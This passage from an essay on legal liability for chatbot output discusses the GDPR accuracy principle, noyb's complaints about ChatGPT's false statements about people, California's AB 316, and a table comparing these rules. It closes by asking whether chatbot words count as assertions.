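The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a rule about truth. Its accuracy principle requires personal data to be accurate, and requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The first requirement is a standard for the data, and the second is a duty on whoever controls how the data are used. The regulation protects only living people, so LG München I found that the publisher couldn't rely on it.

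noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has used the principle against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. noyb said that OpenAI had offered to block the information but claimed that it couldn't correct it. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority about a man who asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed this with true details about his family and home town. noyb argued that a general notice about mistakes doesn't make such data lawful.

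These two complaints are only allegations, but they show how differently the principle applies to databases and language models. A clerk can correct a date of birth in a database by changing one entry, but a model may have no such entry and can produce a different date each time. Blocking the answer, like abstaining, stops the falsehood but doesn't make the system more accurate. The principle also wouldn't cover the grant deadline that Ines asked about, because a deadline isn't information about a person, but it would cover a statement by the chatbot that the panel had rejected her application.

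### California's rule about autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has addressed the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law sets no standard for judging outputs and creates no new duty of care, so the person suing still has to establish a claim under some other law. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. In Matthias's example of the lift that changed its own settings, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability just by blaming the lift, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the lift would do.

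The table compares the rules.

| Rule | What it grades | Whom it binds | Does reasonable care protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (British Columbia) | Whether a statement is accurate and not misleading | Whoever makes the statement | Yes |
| Defamation (Georgia) | Whether a statement is false and a reader would take it as fact | Its publisher | Yes |
| Injunction (Germany) | Whether the operator can support a damaging claim | The operator | No, but a fine for a later breach requires fault |
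| EU Product Liability Directive | Whether a product is safe | Mainly the manufacturer | No, apart from defects nobody could have discovered |
| GDPR accuracy principle | Whether personal data are accurate | The organisation that controls their use | In part, since it must take every reasonable step |
| California's AB 316 | Nothing | Developers, modifiers and users whom someone sues | Yes, if the underlying claim allows it |

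If the chatbot had guessed Ines's deadline correctly, she would have had no claim under any of these rules. The guess would still have violated a knowledge standard, but people rarely sue over a true statement that did them no harm. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots state things without adequate support.

### Liability for words that express nobody's belief

None of these rulings depends on whether a chatbot can make assertions. The British Columbia tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot like any other part of a website. The Georgia court considered how a reader would understand ChatGPT's words and whether OpenAI had been careful. Neither had to decide whether the system believed, knew or meant anything.

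The Munich judgment held Google liable for the overview as Google's own statement, which Vetrugno describes as authorship. This resembles proxy assertion, with Google as the principal, so the judgment might seem to be an exception. But the court also gave Google's right to free speech less weight because the overview came from an algorithm and didn't express a conviction that any person had formed. On theories that define asserting as expressing a belief, the overview might therefore not be an assertion at all.

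A law can hold a company liable for a chatbot's output without settling whether the output is an assertion, just as it can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without settling what the dog intended. One of the Munich court's reasons for holding Google liable was that the publisher would otherwise have had too little protection. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites for claims they hadn't made, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, many false claims would have remained. This reason would apply equally if the overview were not an assertion.
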